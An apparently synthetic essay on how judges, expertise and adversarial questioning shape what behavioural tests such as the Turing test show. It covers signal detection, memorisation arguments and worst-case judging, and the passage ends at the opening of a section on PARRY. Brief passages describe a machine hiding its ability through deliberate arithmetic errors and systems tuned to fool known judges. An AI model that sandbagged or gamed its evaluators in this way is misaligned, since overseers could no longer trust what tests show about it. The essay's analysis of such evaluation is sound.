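# How expert judges and adversarial conditions change what a behavioural test shows

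## What a behavioural test can show, and how its judge can err

A behavioural capability test is a way to infer what a system can do from its observed behaviour alone. Driving tests and oral examinations work this way. The best-known example in artificial intelligence is the Turing test, which grew out of a game the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950. In the test, a person exchanges typed messages with hidden partners and tries to tell the machine from the human.

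Evaluators can sometimes work out what a machine can do by reading its program instead of testing its behaviour. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, calls this white-box evaluation and observes that it gets harder, if not impossible, as systems grow more complex. The alternative is black-box evaluation, which relies on behaviour, and he divides it into three kinds. In human discrimination, people question the system or compare it with humans, as in the Turing test. In problem benchmarks, the system gets a score on a collection of problems. In peer confrontation, the system plays matches, and its result depends on its opponents.

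A behavioural test needs a judge, a human or machine that decides whether the behaviour counts as success. An interrogator is a judge who also asks the questions, and a grader is a judge who scores work against a standard. For two-digit addition, the standard can be an answer key, but many other skills have no key. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) give the example of writing beautiful poetry, which no ready-made benchmark is likely to capture. People have to judge such skills, and they are usually average judges, meaning members of the general population who were not selected or trained for the task.

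### What it means to have a capability

To have a capability, a system must succeed reliably, though in one sense it could do anything it has done even once. Harding and Sharadin illustrate why reliability matters by imagining a program that ignores its input and picks every next word at random from its vocabulary. The program has some chance of printing a correct answer to any question, yet nobody would credit it with knowing law or chemistry. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability only if the model's probability of solving it reaches a lower bound δ, which separates stable ability from lucky guesses. A single failure does not show that a capability is missing, either. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls one failed item "an observation rather than a diagnosis", since ambiguous wording or an accident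 of text generation may explain it.

Reliable success is still not enough to show that someone has an ability. Harding and Sharadin use the example of Kevin, who claims he can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. If he gets a long series of vases right, he may have memorised the answers after seeing the same vases with their labels. Or he may be sorting worn vases from well-kept ones, in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Language models have succeeded on tests in both ways. Harding and Sharadin cite 2019 work by McCoy and colleagues on BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from three crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and its performance fell on examples where those rules gave the wrong answer. Another group found that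 GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect.

Their remedy is to ask whether the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at the task, which they loosely call "trying". They define a model as able to do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever it tries. One way to check for trying is to alter the question. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but rewording the sum should not. A model instructed to always print 57 will fail the first check, and one that prints random numbers between 50 and 60 will fail the second. An interrogator can make such checks on the spot, but a grader with a fixed list of questions can make them only if the list includes them.

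The words "some set of background conditions" make this a generous definition. Under it, a model that adds correctly only after a carefully worded prompt counts as able to add, despite its failures under plainer prompts. That suits somebody who wants to know the most a model could do in anyone's hands. A buyer wants to know what it will do in use, and Harding and Sharadin also allow for this narrower, "deployment-specific" kind of claim. A certificate needs a sense of *capability* closer to the buyer's, meaning what a system reliably does over a stated range of tasks and conditions, not only during the test. Because the range is part of the claim, "strangers take it for a human in five minutes of small talk" and "nobody can tell it from a human" describe different capabilities, and a result can support the first without settling the second.

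### From "it passed" to "it can do this"

Validity is the degree to which a test result supports the conclusion that somebody draws from it. The same result can be valid for one conclusion and worthless for another. If Kevin's examiners show him only vases from the Yuan dynasty, his score bears on Yuan forgeries, and on Ming forgeries only so far as the two kinds of vase are alike. To get from a pass to a capability, one has to accept four premises:

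- The judge would have noticed a failure.
- The questions sample the range of tasks in the claim.
- The conditions of the test match those of the claim.
- Nobody fitted the system to this test or to this kind of judge.

The sampling of questions has a simple mathematical form in Hernández-Orallo's survey. Let M be the set of problems that the claim covers, and let R(π, μ) be the score of system π on problem μ. Average-case performance is

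Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)],

where the sum runs over all problems in M, p(μ) is the probability that problem μ comes up, and E is the expected value. Worst-case performance is the minimum of E[R(π, μ)] over M. Take a hundred kinds of question, all equally likely, and a system that always gets 95 of them right and always gets five wrong. Its average-case score is 0.95 and its worst-case score is zero. Both figures are correct. What separates them is who controls p. An interrogator who makes small talk may never touch the five bad kinds, while one who has found them will ask about nothing else. Developers can push p the other way: Hernández-Orallo remarks that research teams often choose the problems on which they test their own methods, so that a supposed average can in fact be a best case.

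A test's conditions are everything in the situation apart from the questions. For Kevin, they include the lighting and whether he may pick up the vase. For a language model, they include the prompt and the procedure that selects each word from the model's probabilities. If the test is a conversation with a judge, they also include its length and what the judge expects to meet. Psychologists say a test has ecological validity when its setting resembles the one where the ability will matter.

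The premise about fitting fails when the system is test-tuned, meaning its developers have trained, prompted or selected it to do well on a particular test or with a particular kind of judge. This need not involve cheating. A developer who tries twenty versions and keeps the one that judges like best has selected for whatever pleases those judges, which may not be the capability in question. Kevin is an extreme case because he memorised his vases, so his score, though real, supports no conclusion about vases he has not seen.

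When a premise fails, a system that lacks the capability can pass, which is a false pass. A false fail is a fail by a system that has the capability. The strength of a verdict as evidence depends on the rates of both errors. Harder testing makes a pass stronger evidence and can make a fail weaker evidence, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose an observer starts from even odds that a system has the capability. If a lenient judge passes 95% of capable systems and 60% of incapable ones, the observer should be 61% confident that the system is capable after a pass, and 11% confident after a fail. If a strict judge passes 70% of capable systems and 10% of incapable ones, those confidence levels become 87.5% and 25%.

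### Failures that do not show a missing ability

Psychologists have long experience with false fails. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies to machines the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows (the internal rules and states behind a capacity), and performance, which is what it does when prompted to use them. English speakers know how to conjugate "swim" but still sometimes say "I swimmed". Infants drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But in experiments they stare longer at objects that float without support than at objects resting on a surface, so they seem to know that things fall and to have poor control of their hands.

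Some failures persist even after an obstacle that might explain them is removed. Chimpanzees who grow up among English speakers do not learn to speak, but the shape of their vocal tract could be the reason. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which makes a missing competence the more likely explanation. Researchers can test machines in the same way, by removing a constraint that might explain a failure and then repeating the test. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites evidence by Hu and Frank that incidental demands of a task can mask a language model's abilities.

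Judges can also produce false fails by scoring animals and machines against an inflated picture of human competence, a habit Buckner calls "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. A judge who marks a chatbot down for contradicting itself should know how often people contradict themselves under the same questioning, which means giving people the test too.

Firestone mostly defends machines that fail, but he notes in passing that two systems can also perform alike for different underlying reasons, as in a false pass. The distinction is harder to apply when a tester has deliberately sought the failure. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a system that fails under hostile questioning may still have the ability, since it reliably succeeds under friendlier conditions. But the same failure refutes a claim that the system holds up against any questioner.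 Much of the disagreement over adversarial tests arises because the parties have different claims in mind, so it helps to settle which claim is being tested before arguing about the result.

### The judge as a measuring instrument

We can measure whether the judge would have noticed a failure, rather than assume it, using signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and psychologists later adopted. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* (Robson, Searston and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its tools with fingerprints. The researchers recruited 44 professional examiners and 44 novices of similar age, gender and education, and showed each person 24 pairs of prints from real case files. Half the pairs came from the same finger. The researchers chose pairs that were very hard to tell apart, and each examiner saw the same pairs as a matched novice.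 The examiners judged 83% of pairs correctly and the novices 59%.

The totals don't show that examiners outperformed novices mainly on prints from different fingers. Examiners wrongly called these prints the same in 12% of cases, and novices did so in 52%. When the prints came from the same finger, examiners said so 77% of the time and novices 70%. An experimenter who had used only matching pairs would have concluded that training fingerprint examiners does very little. People can make the same mistake with Turing tests. The share of judges who took the machine for a human means little without the share who took the human for a human, because some judges will say "human" to almost anything.

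That leaning towards one answer is bias, or response bias. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well a judge separates two sources, apart from any such leaning. For judgements of one item at a time,

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate).

A hit is a correct "same" and a false alarm is an incorrect "same". The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The pooled counts in the fingerprint experiment give a d′ of about 1.9 for the examiners and 0.5 for the novices. A judge who cannot tell the sources apart has a d′ of zero, no matter how often he says "same". Such a judge can still have high accuracy if one answer is correct much more often than the other. As Robson and colleagues point out, if 1% of people have a disease, a doctor who tells everyone that they are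 healthy is right 99% of the time.

Many tests of AI systems show the judge two candidates together, one human and one machine, and ask which is which. The judge then needs no private threshold for how human is human enough, because, as *A Generalized ideal observer model for decoding sensory neural responses* explains for the general case, the decision rests on a comparison. The formula changes accordingly. Suppose that each candidate gives the judge an impression of humanness that varies from one occasion to the next along a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the human's average lies d′ above the machine's. The judge picks whichever candidate seems more human. The difference between the two impressions has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, since the variances of independent quantities add up. The judge is right whenever this difference is positive, which happens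 with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Turning the equation round gives

d′ = √2 · z(proportion correct).

A judge who picks correctly 76% of the time has z(0.76) = 0.706 and so a d′ of 1.0. At 95% correct, d′ is 2.3. Judges may still favour the left-hand or the first candidate, so experimenters vary the order. Studies can also calculate d′ differently, so their values aren't always comparable. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) uses z(hits) − z(false alarms) for a choice between two texts without dividing by √2, so its figures are about 1.4 times as high as those from the formula above for the same unbiased performance.

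When d′ is well below zero, judges pick the machine as the human much more than half the time. They can tell the two apart, because they are responding to a real difference in the conversations, but they label them the wrong way round.

Test results are harder to interpret when judges can answer "I don't know". Robson and colleagues discuss an experiment in which handwriting examiners judged 73% of cases correctly and called 23% inconclusive, while novices judged 80% correctly and called only 8% inconclusive. The novices gave more correct answers but also made more errors, 12% against the examiners' 4%. Robson and colleagues suggest collecting a forced choice and asking separately whether the evidence was sufficient.

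### When judges find no difference

A pass in a Turing test is a null result, meaning that the judges looked for a difference and did not find one. Zhao and colleagues separate two reasons for this. In an encoding failure, the output holds no distinguishing information. In a readout failure, the output holds that information but the judge does not use it. A pass alone does not show which of these happened, or whether the judges were bored or had too little time.

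A study can test its judges by including a control that judges reliably catch, such as an old and clumsy chatbot. If the same judges under the same conditions spot the old chatbot and miss the new one, boredom is no longer a good explanation for the miss. If they miss both, the study has shown something about its judges but little about the new system. Catching a crude machine only proves that the judges can see crude faults, so a series of controls of increasing quality would show roughly how subtle a fault they can detect. A test can also be too easy to show who has the skill. Robson and colleagues report that people with no formal experience of fingerprints could get many cases right in a proficiency test on which professionals had done exceptionally well.

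Then there is averaging. Suppose that 10% of judges can pick out the machine 95% of the time and that the other 90% guess. Pooled accuracy is

0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.545,

or 54.5%, which corresponds to a d′ of 0.16. With 100 judges who give one verdict each, the standard error under pure guessing is 5 percentage points, so the expected result lies less than one standard error from a coin toss. Guessing alone would produce 55 or more right answers, or 45 or fewer, in over a third of such studies. At the usual 5% level of significance, a study of this size would detect the departure from chance only about one time in nine. With 1,000 verdicts the standard error drops to 1.6 points. The expected 545 right answers then lie nearly three standard errors above chance, a deviation that guessing produces about once in 200 studies, and the study would detect the effect roughly four times in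 five.

Even the larger study would be misleading, because an accuracy of 54.5% suggests that every judge has a little skill, when in fact nine in ten have none and the tenth is almost always right. Distinguishing these cases takes more than one verdict per judge. With twenty verdicts each, almost all of the skilled judges would get 15 or more right, but only about 2% of the guessers would. Among 100 judges, ten skilled judges and perhaps two lucky guessers would reach that score, and a second round with fresh material would expose most of the lucky ones.

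The 54.5% figure is adequate support for the claim that a random member of the public will usually not notice the machine. But the skilled tenth refutes the claim that the machine's output cannot be told from a human's, even though the other 90% of people can't tell the difference.

### Expert judges and hostile ones

The term "expert judge" is ambiguous. A domain expert is skilled in the subject of the test, as a psychiatrist is with patients or a mathematician with proofs. A detection expert is good at telling machine output from human output, whatever the subject. A judge can have one skill without the other. A novelist may see at once that a story is weak but have no idea whether a machine wrote it, and someone who reads chatbot prose all day may recognise the origin of a proof but be unable to find the gap in it. When a machine imitates a particular person, people who know that person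 can notice mistakes without either kind of expertise. For example, a widow reading letters in her late husband's style can notice that he would never have used a certain word.

The kind of expert a test needs depends on what the system is supposed to be able to do. If the claim is that a program writes correct proofs, the test needs a mathematician, and a detection expert's verdict is barely relevant. Detection experts are the judges most likely to disprove a claim that nobody can tell a program's conversation from a person's. Job titles are poor evidence of either skill. Robson and colleagues want novices to take the same test as the professionals, because an expert is someone who consistently does better than most other people. Without a comparison group, a high score could reflect either skill or an easy test.

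Expertise is also different from adversarial intent. Conditions are adversarial when somebody chooses the questioner, the opponent or the question set to make the system fail. A psychiatrist who gives an opinion on a finished transcript is an expert, but she took no part in the questioning and could not follow up a suspicious answer. A teenager who has learned online which riddles chatbots get wrong has no relevant expertise, but may expose a chatbot within a minute. The questioner can even be a program that searches thousands of inputs for ones that make the system fail. Expertise makes the judge more likely to notice a failure, while adversarial questioning makes failures more frequent by shifting the probability p towards inputs the system handles badly. If a study replaces cooperative laypeople with experts who are trying to make the system fail, and the pass rate falls, the fall cannot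 be attributed to either change unless the study also has a group of judges with only the expertise or only the intent.

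## Turing's non-expert jury and the case for harder questioning

Turing described versions of his test in 1948, 1950 and 1952, each with a different kind of judge. None of the judges had to be an expert, but from 1950 onwards Turing let them ask about almost anything. Philosophers have since argued about how clever a judge must be for a pass to mean much.

### What Turing asked of the judge

The earliest version of Turing's test, in his 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery", involves only chess. A rather poor player plays against someone in another room, who is either a second poor player or a person working a "paper machine", a set of written rules followed by hand. Turing thought the first player might find it quite difficult to tell which. A strong player might have found it easier, because she would recognise moves that a weak human doesn't make.

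Two years later, Turing no longer limited the test to chess. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a game in which an interrogator puts written questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then replaces the man with a machine and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. This comparison is the closest the paper comes to setting a pass mark. If interrogators are wrong in 40% of games with a man, a machine that misleads them in 40% of games has done as well as the men.

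The best-known figures in Turing's paper come from his forecast that in about fifty years an "average interrogator" would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He did not say that a machine at this level would have passed. An unbiased interrogator who is right 70% of the time in a three-party test has a d′ of about 0.74, so she can still tell the machine from the human, though not very well. In *The Meta-Turing Test*, Walsh (2017) observes that many people have nevertheless treated the forecast as a rule that a machine passes if it fools 30% of the judges in a five-minute test. He thinks both figures are too lenient and suggests conversations that last thirty minutes or until the judge is certain.

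The same paper contains a much more searching interrogation. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet from thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied with an imaginary oral examination, which he described as his game with one player left out. He wrote that teachers use such examinations to find out whether someone understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

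Turing's examiner asks a machine whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in its sonnet. The machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner offers "a winter's day", which does scan, and the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. A machine that only played a recording of a sonnet would fail at the first question. The examiner alters the question and watches how the answer changes, as Harding and Sharadin recommend, and he needs to know something about poetry to do it.

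Turing also expected the machine to hide its strengths. Perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine, so he proposed that it make deliberate mistakes. In one of his sample exchanges, the answerer takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gives 105,621, which is 100 too low.

The last version comes from a BBC radio discussion, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952). A jury replaces the single interrogator. Its members "should not be expert about machines", and the machine must fool a considerable proportion of them. Each jury judges many times, and sometimes its hidden partner really is a man, which guards against response bias. Turing explained that otherwise the jury could answer "It must be a machine" every time without thinking.

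Turing's jurors were not experts, but they were free to be hostile. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot reports that Turing would let them ask "anything", and that their questions did not have to be real questions, any more than those in a law court are. He thought it would take at least 100 years for a machine to stand any chance with "no questions barred", as the mathematician Max Newman put it. That is twice as long as his 1950 forecast. The simpler explanation for the difference is that he thought a jury that could ask anything was a much harder opponent than an average interrogator with five minutes, though he may instead have grown more pessimistic in two years.

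The rule against experts is also narrower than people often assume. It excludes people who know about machines, who would be the most likely to be experts at detecting one, but allows experts in other subjects. A poet could sit on the jury and question the machine about its sonnet.

### An average judge or an average of judges

Most readers take "average interrogator" to mean an ordinary person. The philosopher Jack Copeland supposes that Turing meant to exclude computer scientists, psychologists and others whose training would make them better at the task. But in *The Turing Test*, Copeland (2000) also lets this lay interrogator ask questions as penetrating and wide-ranging as he or she likes.

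Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, proposes that the average interrogator is mainly a statistic, the average of many people's judgements. Turing wrote of "an average interrogator" in the singular, and elsewhere in the same paper he mentioned using a number of interrogators and compiling statistics. Kabbach places the test in a tradition in psychology that commonly treats differences between individuals as error around a true mean. He accepts that the individual judges could also be non-experts. This fits Turing's 1952 remark, which is plainly about the members of the jury.

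The statistical reading fits Turing's forecast, because a 70% chance makes sense only over many games. Its drawback is that a machine can do well against the average interrogator even if some judges almost always catch it, as in the earlier example of the skilled tenth. Averaging makes sense if judges differ only by chance, but chance doesn't explain why the same judges keep catching the machine.

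### Block on gullible judges and memorised answers

The philosopher Ned Block made two attacks on the test in his 1981 paper "Psychologism and Behaviorism", one of them about judges. If a machine counts as intelligent whenever judges accept it, its intelligence depends on who the judges are. Gullible judges may accept a mindless program that uses clever tricks, and chauvinist judges may reject an intelligent machine because it doesn't think as they do. Choosing better judges would help, but to choose them the organisers would need some other idea of what intelligence is, which the test was supposed to make unnecessary.

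This is a strong objection to a definition of intelligence, but Turing said in 1952 that he did not want to give one. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, he regarded success in the game as sufficient for thinking, but not necessary. Chauvinist judges are therefore not a problem for his view, because a machine that fails may still think. Gullible judges remain a problem, because if a mindless program can fool them, passing is not sufficient either.

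Block's other attack does not depend on bad judges. He first strengthened the test by removing the judge altogether, so that intelligence became the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks whatever. Then he described a machine that has this capacity without being intelligent:

1. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour.
2. Programmers could therefore, in principle, list all the conversations in which one side's replies make sense.
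3. A machine could store the list. After each remark, it would find a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and print the next line.
4. For an hour, this machine would reply sensibly to anything.
5. It would have the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking.

If each step is right, sensible behaviour is not enough for intelligence, and how the machine produces that behaviour also matters. Harder questioning would not help the judge, because the machine never gives a bad answer.

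The weak point is the size of the list. IEEE Spectrum reports that Turing and Newman considered a search of this kind in the 1952 broadcast and thought it might take a computer "thousands of millions of years". According to *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, Copeland uses Turing's remarks to reply that nobody could build such a machine, and that if somebody did, it would take years to answer a question. Block could grant all of this, because he was arguing about what intelligence is, and an imaginary machine is enough for that argument. But the size of the list matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether a real machine that has just passed a test might work this way.

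### Shieber's limit on memorisation

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber turned the point about size into a mathematical argument in "The Turing Test as Interactive Proof" (2007). In an interactive proof, a questioner checks a claim by setting unpredictable challenges. Suppose a woman claims she can tell two brands of cola apart. A tester tosses a coin to decide which brand to pour, and she tastes it and names the brand. If she can't tell them apart, she will be right half the time, so her chance of naming all ten cups correctly is (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand. After ten correct answers, the tester can be fairly sure of her ability without knowing how she does it.

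Shieber treats the Turing test as a proof of this kind, in which the interrogator's questions are the challenges. He also requires that the machine be able to respond sensibly without a memory that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block's machine fails this requirement, because each further remark multiplies the number of conversations on its list. The physical universe can hold only a limited amount of information, so beyond a certain length of conversation, any list that fits in it could cover only a tiny share of what an interrogator might type. A machine that keeps passing is therefore almost certainly not using such a list.

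A rough calculation shows that a list of prepared texts reaches this limit within 300 characters. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that printed English carries about one bit of information per character, so predicting the next character is on average about as hard as predicting a coin toss. An interrogator who types 300 characters, or about 50 to 60 words, is choosing from about 2^300 likely texts, which is roughly 2 × 10^90. A list with one entry for each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe would cover about one in 20 billion of those texts.

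This calculation assumes that the interrogator is unpredictable. If most judges say hello, ask where their partner lives and move on to the weather, a far shorter list will cover much of what they type. An inventive judge therefore makes memorisation harder, even if she is no better than others at spotting a bad answer.

Shieber's limit also excludes only one kind of false pass. A small program can still rely on crude rules, as BERT did on tests of inference. To conclude that a machine is intelligent, one has to accept that a compact and general ability to converse is enough for intelligence. Shieber thinks it is, but someone who shares Block's view could still ask how the machine produces its answers.

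### Moor on a pass as evidence

The philosopher James Moor had already suggested in his 1976 paper "An Analysis of the Turing Test" that a pass is inductive evidence that makes it reasonable to believe the machine thinks, though later discoveries could overturn that belief. People conclude that others think from what they say and do, without examining their brains. A conversation can touch on nearly every activity that would count as a sign of thinking. Moor argued that if a machine holds up in many such conversations, the same kind of inference applies to it. If an engineer then opened the machine and found Block's list inside, people would have good reason to change their minds.

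The philosopher Douglas Stalker objected in 1978 that a computer's program and circuits explain its behaviour, so we don't need to suppose that it thinks. Moor answered that explanations at different levels can both be true. An account of somebody's neurons, for example, doesn't show that she isn't thinking. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* objects instead that Turing cared about the nature of intelligence as well as the evidence for it. That may be true of Turing, but it doesn't weaken the inference from behaviour.

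Moor leaves open how much evidence a pass provides. In a passage that Kabbach quotes, he asks whether an interrogator's chance of identifying the machine is significantly above 50% "after n minutes or m questions", but he does not fix n or m. A machine could therefore pass after three polite questions or three hundred hostile ones, though few people would find both results equally impressive.

### Dennett on clever probing

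The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended Turing's test in "Can Machines Think?" (1985), on condition that the judges make full use of their freedom to ask anything. He compared it to a quick test for a great city, which a city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, one can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sporting contest, and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. These things don't make a city great, but a city that offers all of them will nearly always have a great deal else. Dennett argued that conversation works in the same way. Nobody can prepare for every question, so a machine that answers whatever a clever judge asks must have a wide range of other abilities.

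Dennett noted that the Chamber of Commerce in Great Falls, Montana, could get the town onto his list by hiring some basketball players, forty musicians and a cook, and renting a cheap Rembrandt. Great Falls would then be like a system tuned to pass a test. This works because the town knows in advance what the test checks. A system can't know in advance what an interrogator who can ask anything will ask, and Dennett relied on this to make an ability harder to fake than to have. The organisers of some later contests restricted the questions, which removed much of this protection.

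Dennett also tried the method himself, on CYRUS, a program Janet Kolodner had written to answer questions as if it were Cyrus Vance, the American secretary of state. It could answer a question about when Vance's wife had last met the wife of the Israeli prime minister. Dennett asked it whether Vance had ever met a female head of state, to test whether it could identify Indira Gandhi and Margaret Thatcher as women. It could not answer yes or no. It had handled similar questions well, so a visitor who asked only those would have greatly overestimated it.

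### The arithmetic of probing

A simple model shows how much clever questions can matter. Suppose that each question has a probability p of exposing an incapable system, and that the questions are independent. The system then survives k questions with probability

(1 − p)^k.

| Chance that one question exposes the system (p) | Survives 8 questions | Survives 20 questions | Questions needed for a 95% chance of exposure |
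|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 85% | 67% | 149 |
| 0.1 | 43% | 12% | 29 |
| 0.3 | 6% | 0.08% | 9 |

A short conversation allows at most about eight questions. If they are small talk, with p at 0.02, the incapable system will usually pass. Asking better questions improves detection faster than asking more of the same kind.

A question exposes the system only if it causes an error and the judge notices. If small talk causes an error 4% of the time and a layperson notices half of the errors, p is 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02. If a hostile question causes an error 40% of the time and an expert notices three-quarters of them, p is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3.

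Suppose an observer starts from even odds that a system is capable, and capable systems never slip. If p, the chance that a question exposes an incapable system, is 0.02, surviving eight questions should raise the observer's confidence that the system is capable from 50% to only 54%. If p is 0.3, confidence should rise to 95%. But real people slip under hard questioning, and capable machines may too. If each hard question also has a 2% chance of making a capable system look incapable, a pass still justifies 94% confidence. However, 15% of capable systems now fail, and a system that fails still has a 14% chance of being capable.

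Real questions are seldom independent, and eight that probe the same weakness may amount to one. In the extreme case, a system that survives the first question always survives the rest, so at p = 0.3 it gets through 70% of the time instead of 6%. A machine can also use one excuse for many questions. Turing allowed it "all sorts of tricks", and, as IEEE Spectrum points out, it could pretend to be a foreigner who knows little of the local language and culture. A judge who accepts this will forgive many bad answers. But Turing's examiner builds each follow-up question on the last answer, so a slightly wrong reply can make the next question much more likely to expose the machine.

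Judges also differ in skill, so using an average value of p understates how often a system survives. Suppose half the judges ask questions with p at 0.02 and half with p at 0.3. With the average p of 0.16, the formula gives a system a 25% chance of surviving eight questions. It would actually survive with 85% of the weak judges and 6% of the strong ones, or about 45% overall.

### French on questions that only a human could answer

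Harder questions may make a pass more convincing, but Robert French, a cognitive scientist, argued in "Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test" (1990) that the hardest questions would expose any machine that had not lived a human life, however intelligent it was. He imagined an island where the only flying creatures are seagulls. Its philosophers decide that something can fly if nobody can tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters and bats fail this test even though they can fly, because it tests for flying like a seagull rather than for flying in general.

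French's argument begins with associations that people pick up over a lifetime without noticing. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word faster after they have seen "bread". They also have opinions about things they have never considered, such as how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal, or how well a pen would serve as a weapon. An interrogator could put such questions to a sample of people the day before the test and then ask the hidden players the same questions. French claimed that a machine that had never eaten breakfast or held a pen would give the wrong pattern of answers. He concluded, in a passage Kabbach quotes, that only "things that have experienced the world as we have experienced it" could pass the test.

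French thought it was impossible to forbid such questions, because people use the same associations in ordinary thinking, including when they make analogies, and there is no clear line between questions that depend on these associations and questions that don't.

A better reply is that a machine might learn the associations without living a human life. In 2001 the computer scientist Peter Turney took a sample of French's own questions and answered them with statistics from a search engine that covered about 350 million web pages. If people often write about two things together, a program can infer that they associate them. The experiment undermines the claim that no disembodied machine could answer such questions, because French had treated a human life as the only source of these associations and Turney found another in written language. It does not show that a machine could survive a determined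 interrogator, who would invent new questions after seeing how it answered the old ones.

French's point about what a strict test measures still holds. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) illustrate it in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* with a program whose copies all know a password. Another program may be able to imitate it perfectly once it has learned the password, but until then a single question will reliably distinguish the two. That question shows only that one program hasn't been told the password.

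A human judge who relies on what seems normal to her may unintentionally test whether someone shares her culture. Kabbach cites an online discussion in which someone proposed to unmask machines by mentioning "that September 11th thing", arguing that any human would get the reference. Another user replied that 70% of the world's population would not.

Whether such questions are fair therefore depends on the claim being tested. They are fair if the claim is that nobody can tell the machine from a person, since an odd opinion about breakfast cereal is a real difference between the two. But such an opinion proves very little about whether the machine can think. Turing's questions about the sonnet are a better test of thinking, because a good answer requires understanding metre and meaning, and an intelligent foreigner could give one.

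However, hard imitation games can measure more than resemblance. Mitropolsky and colleagues had nine language models imitate one another and try to catch the imitators. The resulting scores sorted the models in broadly the same way as standard benchmarks. The judging models used quirks of style but also asked questions about science and logic. Since the models were imitating other models, the result can't establish what a test of humanness measures, but it suggests that ability and success at imitation can be correlated.

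### Passing on average and passing against the best judge

The dispute over judges has the same mathematical form as the earlier one over questions. Let A(f, m) be the probability that judge f correctly picks out machine m in a three-party game, and let w(f) be the share of the population made up of judges like f. A machine passes on average if

Σ w(f) · A(f, m) ≤ c,

where c is whatever limit the organisers choose. Turing's forecast corresponds to a c of 0.7. It passes in the worst case if

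A(f, m) ≤ 1/2 + ε for every judge f,

where ε is a small allowance above guessing. The machine that only the skilled tenth could detect passes on average and fails in the worst case.

A sample of ordinary judges can support an average-case pass, but no sample can prove a worst-case one, because a new judge may always ask a better question. Mitropolsky and colleagues define a pass with respect to a particular judge, human or machine, and treat indistinguishability to every judge as a much stronger requirement. They note that there is no good way to test this stronger requirement, because there may be infinitely many contexts to try. Testers can instead search for a judge who reliably tells the difference. The claim of indistinguishability becomes more credible if good judges try hard and fail, and it is false if one succeeds repeatedly. Walsh suggests something close to the worst-case standard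 for two-party tests, where a machine would pass only if no judge identified it. He then considers passing a machine that fools 90% of the judges, since people make mistakes too.

A proposal from 2025 applies the worst case to the judge instead. Messina (2025), in *Dual Turing Test*, wants judges who can detect machines reliably, even when the machine's replies are the hardest ones to detect. In each round, the judge sees a human reply and a machine reply to the same prompt and picks one as the machine's. Messina looks for the judging strategy

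f* = arg max over f of [ min over allowed replies of the share of rounds that f gets right ].

The worst-case accuracy of a strategy f is its accuracy against the machine replies that lower it most. The best strategy, f*, has the highest worst-case accuracy. If that accuracy is at least 0.7, the judge is sure of catching the machine in at least 70% of rounds, whatever the machine does within the rules.

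Messina's 70% happens to match Turing's figure, but it is a minimum for the best judge, whereas Turing's was a maximum for the average judge. Both could be true of the same machine.

In Messina's game, the machine's side chooses its replies with full knowledge of the judge's strategy. A developer who tunes a system against a known kind of judge does roughly the same thing. Judges who were excellent at spotting last year's systems may therefore do badly against a new system whose developers have studied how they judge.

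Messina also requires that both replies reach a minimum quality and that neither be much better than the other, so that the judge can't win merely because the machine writes far worse or far better than the human. The rule makes sense if the goal is to detect machines, but it removes much of the evidence about what a machine can do, because a test of ability should reveal when the machine's reply is plainly worse than the human's.

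## Early passes: PARRY, the Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

The first programs to pass anything like a Turing test were much simpler than the machines philosophers had argued about. PARRY, which the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues wrote at Stanford University in the early 1970s, played a patient with paranoia. The program that won the first Loebner Prize in 1991 offered judges "whimsical conversation". In 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine. In each case, the role or topic gave judges a reason to forgive strange answers.

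### How PARRY worked

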